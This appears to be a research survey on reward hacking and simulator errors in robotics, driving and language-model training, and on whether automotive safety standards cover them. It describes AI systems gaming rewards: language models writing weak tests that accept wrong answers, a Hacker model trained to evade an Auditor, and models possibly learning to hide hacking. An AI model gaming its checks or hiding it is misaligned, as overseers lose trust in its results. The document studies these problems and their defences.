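In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed one parameter at a time to find errors in robot benchmarks. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every step of the simulated physics and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It can replay an episode exactly or repeat the recorded commands with one physics parameter changed.

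In one RoboTwin benchmark task, a robot has to put a can in a basket. A policy called LingBot-VA placed the can correctly and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

The cause was an error in PhysX, the program that computed the physics. PhysX ignored very small triangles when it measured the distance between the can and the basket's thin wall, so it reported overlaps between objects that were not touching. The median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart within a single 4-millisecond step, and moving them 21.5 millimetres in that time requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

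LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes across five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained a flagged event of this kind. Zhou and colleagues replayed the flagged episodes with the separation speed limited to 1 metre per second around the event. This turned 21 of the 40 failures into successes, but it also turned 10 of the 19 successes with a flagged event into failures, since a can thrown out of the basket may land back in it. The success rate therefore rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 percent. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without a flagged event, and no outcome changed.

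They also compared three changes on 21 failures from the can task, this time leaving each change on until the end of the episode:

| Change to the simulator | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More rounds of calculation per step | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

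All three changes turned most of the failures into successes, so a rescued episode alone does not identify the faulty parameter. The can's speed is better evidence, because only the limit kept it low. Even the limit treats only a symptom of the false contact. When Zhou and colleagues left the limit on throughout new episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on another task fell from 90 to 50 percent.

A replay repeats the old commands, so it cannot show how the policy would have reacted to the corrected physics. Zhou and colleagues repaired the distance calculation and ran the policy, LingBot-VA, again. It succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original simulator. Another policy, HyVLA, had scored higher than LingBot-VA in the original benchmark results but succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes after the repair. The difference between the two policies after the repair is small enough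 to be due to chance.

The benchmark's hand-written demonstrations are further evidence that the test was at fault. They use the exact position of every object and were not trained, so they cannot have learned to rely on the error. Of 22 failed demonstrations of the can task, 16 contained a flagged event, and 13 succeeded with the limit on.

This error explains few failures elsewhere. On RoboTwin's other 45 tasks, 12 of LingBot-VA's 146 failures contained a flagged event, and such events were rare in two MuJoCo benchmarks. On two other benchmarks, reviewers judged fewer than a third of the flags to be real errors. The flaw could become more serious if a policy were trained in the simulator, because training could reward throws that happen to land in the basket.

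### When nobody can measure the intended objective

Engineers can easily see whether a can is in a basket. But when they have no measure of what the designers want, a high proxy score may not show whether a policy is gaming its reward or doing its job well. They can ask people to judge samples of its behaviour, but a sample may miss rare failures, and the judges may disagree or overlook subtle gaming of the reward. Engineers can also compare the policy with one they already trust, although Pan and colleagues' detectors did this unreliably.

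Another option is to keep a second measure out of training and see whether it agrees with the proxy. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because they share the same gap. For example, a second driving score that also leaves out collisions from behind would not expose a planner that changes lanes too close in front of other cars.

Identifying hacking requires some judgement even in programming, where hidden tests can check an answer. Deng and colleagues count an attempt as hacking if the program solves the problem but the model also wrote a test function too weak to catch mistakes. Such an attempt would be a success if only the program were judged, so the amount of hacking they report depends partly on their definition.

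### Tests that sample and tests that search

Automotive safety engineers mainly test how systems behave in different situations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the learned part of a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. The paper describes the SOTIF process as repeated testing and modification until the remaining risk is acceptable.

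Scenario tests and test driving estimate how often outside conditions cause a fixed system to fail. If engineers train the system further, the old estimate may no longer apply. In the earlier example of an exploit whose odds double in each round of training, the policy uses the exploit about once in a thousand attempts after ten rounds. A test of 500 attempts would miss it about 60 percent of the time. After another ten rounds, the policy would use it in about half of all attempts, and engineers could not have predicted this increase by running more tests on the old version.

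A project mainly concerned with insufficient function can also involve optimization. Borg and colleagues chose among trained detectors using a formula, which they call a fitness function, and found that it encoded essential trade-offs. A formula that gives too little weight to missed pedestrians would favour the wrong detector. Choosing among a few detectors optimizes the formula much less strongly than training directly on it would.

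To find gaps that later training might exploit, engineers can use an optimizer to look for them on purpose. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, apply this idea to learned simulators. Let V_π(M) be the value of a policy π in the real environment M, and V_π(M̂) its value in the simulator M̂. They look for the simulator that minimizes the worst disagreement any policy can produce:

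min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

Comparing every policy in this way is impractical, so they train a policy whose reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error. The policy moves towards situations that the simulator predicts badly, and they use the data it collects there to correct the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the worst disagreement is at most a constant times the largest total error a policy can collect. A large total error does not imply a large disagreement, because a policy might collect errors that don't affect the task.

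In five simulated control tasks, this method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On the pendulum task, it cut error in those situations from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised average error from 0.055 to 0.076, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have preferred the standard simulator.

Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators for four tasks. Policies trained in their simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four, while policies trained in the standard simulators failed in three. The "real" environments were also simulated. With a physical robot or car, collecting data where the simulator is least accurate could be dangerous, because some of those situations would be falls or near-crashes.

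Searching for exploits complements mileage testing but cannot replace it. A search can show that an exploit exists, but it doesn't estimate how often harm will occur in ordinary traffic. If it finds no exploit, later training that searches more widely may still find one. Mileage testing can estimate the rate of harm, but it may never reach a situation that only an optimizer would look for.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

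Deng and colleagues also tried to predict reward hacking before a costly training run begins. They trained language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained known loopholes. In one version, the instructions mention a function that will test the program but don't include that function, so the model can write its own, which accepts wrong answers. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which the model hacks in at least half of its attempts.

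Their predictor, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that the language model will solve each problem correctly, hack it or do something else, without simulating the whole model. It samples attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the odds according to the reward they earn. This resembles the example of an exploit whose odds double in each round, except that SimHack learns the size of each change from earlier training runs. It also estimates how hacking on one problem affects the others.

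Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset for the larger model's eight training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent, and the predicted and actual order of the plans had a correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each plan to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. Counting hacks before training would not have been enough to predict onset, because models that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner.

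Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose four promising problem orders from a set they had designed by hand. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems tended to make hacking start earlier, possibly because the model rarely solves the later, harder problems honestly, so honest solutions compete less with hacks. More attempts per problem could also make hacking start earlier, consistent with extra attempts making a rare exploit easier to find.

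A later onset helps if engineers stop training before it, but the loophole remains. SimHack also needs earlier runs on problems from the same set and a detector that recognizes the hack, so it cannot warn of a loophole that nobody has noticed. The experiments covered only programming, so it is unclear how well the method would work for driving or robotics.

### Remedies for insufficient function

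Better sensing makes it less likely that a triggering condition will cause an error. If glare hides a truck from a camera, for example, radar may still detect it. Additional sensors cost money, and more sensitive detection can cause more false alarms. Uber added its braking delay because of such alarms, so engineers also have to decide how the car should respond to uncertain detections.

Restricting operating conditions keeps the system away from some triggers. A company can keep its cars off motorways or stop the service in fog, but this makes the service less useful. The car also has to recognize when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, which is another perception task it may do badly. A narrow domain makes the evidence easier to collect, but Borg and colleagues still produced a large safety case for a system they had deliberately limited to a minimal domain.

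Handing control to a person can prevent harm when the software fails, provided the person is attentive and has enough time and information. The failures in Tempe and Austin show that handover needs its own tests, including tests of how people behave after hours without an incident. None of these three remedies changes what training rewards.

### Constraints instead of weights

The direct remedy for reward hacking is to correct the reward, as the second version of NAVSIM did by adding a factor for red lights. This works only for loopholes that someone has found. Deng and colleagues point out that closing every loophole in advance becomes harder as training environments grow more complex.

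Even when designers have listed everything that matters, they still have to decide how much weight each part should have. A constraint lets them specify how often the policy may break a rule instead. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, train a policy π to maximize

J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k),

where J_R is the average reward, J_k is how often the policy breaks rule k, and d_k is the permitted rate. The multiplier λ_k is a penalty weight that rises while violations exceed the permitted rate and falls when they drop below it.

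Girgis and colleagues applied the method to a driving model with 3 billion parameters, allowing a violation rate of 1 percent for each rule. They tested it on difficult scenes from NAVSIM's second version. The results below, for the recorded scenes, are scores out of 1:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Equal weights in one reward | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 0.953 | 0.891 | 0.957 |
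| Staying in the drivable area | 0.789 | 0.625 | 0.928 |
| Progress | 0.836 | 0.968 | 0.796 |
| Overall score | 0.651 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

With equal weights, the policy made more progress but left the drivable area much more often. The published subscores suggest an explanation other than reward hacking, because the policy almost certainly did worse on these scenes even by its own reward. That reward gave a quarter of its weight each to collisions, the drivable area, driving direction and a combined term that includes progress. The drops in the first three lowered the reward by about 0.08 points, so the combined term would have had to rise by about 0.33 to make up for them. Progress rose by only 0.13, and comfort hardly changed.

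The training method may have distorted the reward weights. It samples a group of paths for each scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each path's reward, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If all the paths stay on the road and differ only in progress, this division makes the differences in progress count fully, however small a weight the designers gave progress. Girgis and colleagues avoid the distortion by scaling each part of the reward separately before combining them. With constraints in both cases, this raised the drivable-area score from 0.887 to 0.928.

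The constrained policy still missed its target of 0.99 for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, at least on these harder scenes. A constraint also shares any gap in the rule it enforces, such as NAVSIM's exemption for many collisions from behind.

### Searching for exploits in a learned reward

When the reward is a neural network, designers cannot find its gaps by reading a formula. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognize answers that earned their scores illegitimately from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker also gets reward for answers that the Auditor accepts as genuine, which pushes it toward exploits that are harder to detect.

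The Auditor then helps to train an ordinary policy, whose reward is

R × A^γ.

Here R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how strongly A affects the result. With γ = 1, a hacked answer with R = 10 and A = 0.1 receives 1 point, while a genuine answer with R = 6 and A = 0.9 receives 5.4. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small A would raise it.

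In programming tasks with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming from 3.8 percent to 56.9 percent. With the Auditor, the rate after training was 18.4 percent, and the model also solved slightly more problems on hidden tests. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without the Auditor, reduced the rate only to 32.3 percent.

Beigi and colleagues keep the Auditor fixed while the final policy trains, so a long enough search might find answers that fool both the reward model and the Auditor. They consider the Auditor robust because it already trained against a model rewarded for evading it. Deng and colleagues are more cautious about including hack detectors in rewards, because models may learn to hide their hacking.

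### Repairing the simulator or avoiding its weak points

One common remedy for model exploitation is to make the policy pessimistic about situations where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. The penalty for disagreement in the ANYmal audit was meant to do this. But Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that such caution limits how well a policy can generalize. For example, a robot that could safely cross gravel might avoid it only because nobody had recorded it walking on gravel.

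Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead propose repairing the simulator with human judgements of realism. A person compares two simulated sequences of movement and picks the more physically plausible one. In their example, one sequence reaches the goal of a maze in 3 steps by passing through a wall, and the other takes 7 steps to go around it. The person should reject the shortcut as unrealistic, but if asked to judge task performance, they might prefer it and so reinforce the exploit.

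Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to a sequence σ. The method treats the chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))).

If the values are −2 for the path through the wall and −5 for the path around it, the formula gives a 95 percent chance that the person will prefer the path through the wall. When the person instead chooses the path around it, training adjusts the simulator to make passing through the wall less likely. RENEW concentrates its questions where several copies of the simulator disagree.

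With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised prediction accuracy in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the questions started from random places. A simulator trained from scratch this way needed about a million labels to do as well as one trained directly on a thousand examples of correct movement. The labels came from a program that knew the true movements, so the experiments do not show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the repair by prediction accuracy and uncertainty, but in Singh's audit better predictions did not reliably lead to better policies.

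### When one remedy creates the other hazard

Raising a collision penalty can turn a reckless car into one that will not move. The simple reward used earlier gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts a penalty for each crash. If a policy crashes once per 100,000 kilometres, it earns 0.999 points per kilometre with a penalty of 100 points. With a penalty of 10 million, it loses 99 points per kilometre, so standing still scores better. A car that will not move is useless to passengers, and it is dangerous if it stops in a motorway lane.

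The car now scores poorly both by its reward and by what its designers want, which suggests insufficient function. If better training reduced its crashes to one per 100 million kilometres, driving would again earn a positive reward, at 0.9 points per kilometre. If the designers added a bonus for movement instead, they might create a new gap between the reward and what they want, because the car could collect the bonus by driving round an empty car park.

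Girgis and colleagues' results may show a milder version of this effect. Their constraints lowered progress from 0.836 to 0.796, and a constrained version of another training method lowered it to 0.721 but achieved the best collision score. Excessive caution may not explain all of that loss, because the original policy may have made some of its progress by leaving the road. Pessimism about uncertain predictions had a more extreme effect in the ANYmal audit, where the best strategy became ending the episode immediately.

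Remedies for insufficient function can also make a flawed reward more harmful. In Pan and colleagues' COVID-19 simulation, more accurate information slightly lowered the true reward. Letting a car hand control to a person could create a similar problem if each handover ended the training episode without penalty. A car about to crash could then avoid the collision penalty by handing over one second before impact, leaving the person too little time to react. Designers could penalize the car for any crash within several seconds of a handover, but if the penalty were too high, the car might learn never to hand over control.

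## Whether safety standards already cover reward hacking

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, may already cover reward hacking, which would weaken the contrast between insufficient function and excess optimization. One of the two kinds of functional insufficiency the standard recognizes is an insufficient specification. A reward function is a kind of specification because it sets out what training should aim for, so reward hacking could count as the result of an insufficient one. The standard's published scope mentions neither rewards nor training, so whether it covers reward hacking depends on how one reads its definitions.

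### The case that SOTIF already includes it

ISO's description of the scope includes two levels at which a specification can be insufficient. One is "the intended functionality at the vehicle level", which would include a rule about when a car must stop. The other is the implementation of the electrical and electronic elements that carry out the function. A reward function fits the second level better, because engineers use it to build one element, the driving policy. The reward used in Tartu was an incomplete specification in the ordinary sense. It contained no penalty for entering the junction by driving round the end of the stop line, so the policy did that.

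Koopman and Widen's reading of the standard supports this. They paraphrase "insufficiency of specification" as incomplete requirements, and they consider some gaps inevitable on public roads, partly because hazards may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning very numerous but each very rare. In an invented example, if 10,000 hazards each occur once per billion kilometres, a fleet meets one of them every 100,000 kilometres, and removing a hundred of them lowers that rate by only 1 percent. Koopman and Widen do not discuss rewards, but a penalty forgotten in a reward function looks much like any other forgotten requirement.

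Two other sources connect requirements more closely to rewards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is India's identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report. It explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data, together with any loss function, replaces a formal specification. (A loss function is a score that training minimizes, so it acts as a reward with the sign reversed.) The safety company UL gives an example in which an insufficient specification leaves a certain kind of animal out of the training set. The trained detector then misses such an animal on the road, and UL calls the animal's presence the triggering condition.

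If a missing animal in the data counts as an insufficiency of specification, a missing penalty in the reward should count too. This is an inference, since neither source applies ISO 21448's definition to a reward. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University come close to the same view from the software side. After presenting CoastRunners and reward hacking, they equate the "AI alignment problem" (getting AI systems to do what people intend) with a requirements problem. They recommend familiar requirements engineering work, such as identifying who might be affected and anticipating side effects.

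### Which document counts as the specification

A development team may have written requirements as well as a reward, and the two can disagree. Suppose the team in Tartu had also written down that cars must wait at red lights. The detour round the stop line could then fall into three categories. Sisask and colleagues did not classify it in these terms, so the table is an interpretation:

| What counts as the specification | Category of the detour | Where an engineer would look for the cause |
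|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Insufficiency of specification | The reward |
| The written rule | Performance insufficiency | Perception and control |
| The written rule, with the reward as a mistake in carrying it out | Systematic fault | The development process |

The second row fits poorly because the car was capable of stopping. The third row would put the hazard under ISO 26262 instead of SOTIF.

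*Risk Management Core* states the difficulty more precisely. Let T be the set of behaviours the specification prescribes and H the set of hazardous behaviours. The overlap, T ∩ H, contains hazards that come from following the specification, and H \ T contains hazardous departures from it. In the paper's example, a rule makes a car stop if a pedestrian is near a crosswalk. A pedestrian crosses between the car and the crosswalk, too far from the crosswalk to trigger the rule. The car keeps its speed, as specified, and may hit the pedestrian. This behaviour belongs to T ∩ H, and engineers can find the hazard by checking the rule against unusual pedestrian behaviour.

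The red-light detour also belongs to T ∩ H if T means whatever the reward favours, but it belongs to H \ T if T means the written rule. In the second case, engineers could study the rule at length without finding anything wrong with it.

A missing requirement causes harm about as often as the forgotten situation occurs on the road, whereas training can make a behaviour far more common if the reward fails to penalize it. This is a reason to treat the two differently in practice, but it does not show that a reward falls outside the definition.

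### Triggers and attackers

Some reward hacking fits SOTIF's causal chain, in which a condition in the driving scenario triggers a weakness. In Tartu, that condition would be a red light whose stop line covers only one lane, and the car created neither the light nor the line.

SOTIF's idea of a trigger fits less well when a policy itself brings about the condition it is rewarded for. The boat in CoastRunners met the same three targets again and again because it kept steering back to them. A list of weather, road layouts and other road users would also have had no entry for the falls of Singh's simulated robots on flat ground. The idea therefore suits some cases and misses others, which does not show that reward hacking as a whole is outside the standard.

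ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Both exclusions concern people acting on purpose, so neither removes reward hacking, which needs no attacker. But the exclusions affect which methods a SOTIF team will use. Security engineers assume that somebody is looking for the weakest point and will use it, whereas SOTIF analysts mostly estimate how often ordinary traffic will expose a weakness. Those estimates fail if training has been searching for weaknesses.

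TR 5469, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes attacks that closely resemble reward hacking. An attacker can use optimization to compute tiny changes to an image that make a neural network misread it. In reward hacking, the training process is the optimizer, and it changes the policy instead of the image. TR 5469 discusses the two problems in separate clauses, and some of its security advice would not carry over to reward hacking. For example, it allows developers to omit protection in some cases if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. That reasoning depends on an attacker's motives, so it doesn't apply to a training process, which can find an exploit without having a motive.

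*Risk Management Core* criticizes ISO 21448 for referring to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. This omission is more serious for rewards than for written rules. Engineers can compare a written rule with traffic law or court cases, as the paper proposes, but a gap in a reward may be visible only after millions of attempts. Methods for finding such gaps exist outside the standards, including tests that use an optimizer to search for exploits, but nothing in ISO 21448's published scope requires teams to use them. Knox and colleagues also developed eight sanity checks for reward functions, one of which compares a crash with staying parked, and found flaws in nearly all the published rewards they could check.

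### A clause on reward hacking

TR 5469 deals with reward hacking in clause 8.4.3.1, "Reward hacking algorithms", which describes AI that finds a way to "game" its reward function. The resulting solution is mathematically better, but dangerous if it violates assumptions that hold in the real setting. In the clause's example, a camera that sweeps an area and earns reward for detecting people learns to follow the people it has found, so it may miss critical events elsewhere.

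The camera can score more by following one person than by sweeping every area. Suppose it can watch one of four areas at a time and earns 1 point for each second in which it sees a person, and one person stays in the first area. Sweeping all four areas equally earns 15 points a minute, while watching only the first earns 60. The camera's behaviour then creates a blind spot in the other three areas, even though its detector works perfectly.

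One of the two countermeasures in the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition is an independent system that verifies the reward the main system claims, and that learns and adapts to counter the main system. The Auditor tested by Beigi and colleagues is a partial example, because it adapted while training against the Hacker but stayed fixed while the final policy trained.

The other countermeasure is a reward function that is trained in advance, is based only on the desired outcome, and has no direct relationship to the main function. For the boat, this could mean rewarding its finishing position instead of the points it earns for hitting targets. Separating the reward from the policy should make it harder for the policy to influence its own score. But developers still have to know how to measure the desired outcome, and Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit errors in a fixed, learned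 reward.

In a note in a later clause, TR 5469 clears up a confusion over the word "validation". Machine learning engineers often use it for checking that training has converged, meaning that further training changes little. A policy that circles the lagoon at a steady high score would pass this check. Safety engineers use the word for evidence that the finished system is safe. TR 5469 warns that convergence does not guarantee quality and cites reward hacking as an example.

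The clause shows that people who write safety standards know about the problem, but it sets no limit on how often gaming may occur and prescribes no test for it. The consultancy exida (2025), in slides that appear to describe TR 5469, says the document "does not include requirements". According to exida, requirements based on it will be included in the next version of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 was derived. If so, binding functional safety standards might cover reward hacking before SOTIF does.

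### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

The car industry's document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and is not limited to particular AI methods. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance, which falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. If training rewarded such a unit only for fuel economy, it might learn to run the engine dangerously hot, which would be a case of reward hacking that ISO 21448 does not cover.

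Only a preview of ISO/PAS 8800, containing its table of contents and introduction, is free to read. None of the headings mentions reinforcement learning or reward hacking. The only kind of learning with its own section on deriving safety requirements is supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with known answers. ISO's list of what the document adapts from TR 5469 includes physical and virtual testing, confidence in development tools, and redundancy, but not reward hacking. ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

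The heading closest to reward hacking is "Alignment of intention", a short subsection of an annex on development measures in ISO's August 2024 draft. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. The final table of contents lists only the annex's main title, so it does not show whether ISO kept the subsection. The heading suggests that the drafters considered the gap between what developers intend and what a system learns, but it is little evidence of how they dealt with that gap.

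Koopman and Widen explain that under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, developers instead define an acceptable level of risk and then build a safety case to show that the vehicle meets it. They must also track measures of safety after deployment and use the results to correct the system. Each clause sets a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", topics for the developers to consider, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at the Uber unit whose test car had crashed in Tempe, told the magazine that developers can't "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

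None of these accounts of UL 4600 mentions reward hacking, but that is weak evidence that the standard omits it, because its lists of prompts are extensive and one of them could well raise the issue. The standard's scope, as reproduced in the GlobalSpec catalogue, describes the lists as non-exhaustive, so a developer could not dismiss reward hacking just because no prompt mentioned it. A safety case for a policy trained by reinforcement learning would be unconvincing if it never discussed the reward, but an assessor would have to notice the omission.

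ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, according to its catalogue data, and ISO 21448 is also due for revision. Either revision could include an explicit provision on rewards.

### Definition and detection

Until then, a company can choose its own reading. Koopman and Widen write that "a standard should say what it means" and warn against relying on generous interpretations of existing terms, because companies that mainly want to comply have an incentive to choose the cheapest one. They were writing about other gaps, such as driverless cars that block fire engines, but the warning applies here too. A team that counts only written requirements as specifications can leave its reward out of its SOTIF analysis, whereas counting the reward as one would require the team to argue that it is sufficient.

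SOTIF testing could still catch reward hacking without anyone examining the reward. Testers observe what the car does, and they are more likely to see an exploit that training has made common than a rare error. If a policy drives round the stop line at one red light in ten, testers who observe it at 50 red lights will miss this only about 0.5 percent of the time. They would almost certainly miss a detector error that occurs at one red light in 10,000.

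This works only if the test does not have the same gap. A test that used the Tartu simulator's own stop-line rule would have passed the detour every time, whereas CARLA counted it as a violation. An analysis that starts from dangerous actions, such as entering a junction on red, could also have led testers to the right measurement. PAS 8800 includes an informative example of one such method, *system-theoretic process analysis*, in which analysts list unsafe actions and then work out how they could occur.

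Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as satisfying a set of constraints, of which an acceptable level of risk is only one. This would make the classification less important. A constraint against entering a junction on red would apply whether the car entered because of a weak detector, a missing requirement or a badly chosen reward. Developers would still have to think of the constraint and measure violations correctly.

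ISO 21448's definition can plausibly include a flawed reward, at least in a road vehicle whose safety depends on awareness of its surroundings. It is much less clear that a team following the standard would find the flaw, particularly if the same people designed the reward and the tests using the same assumptions.
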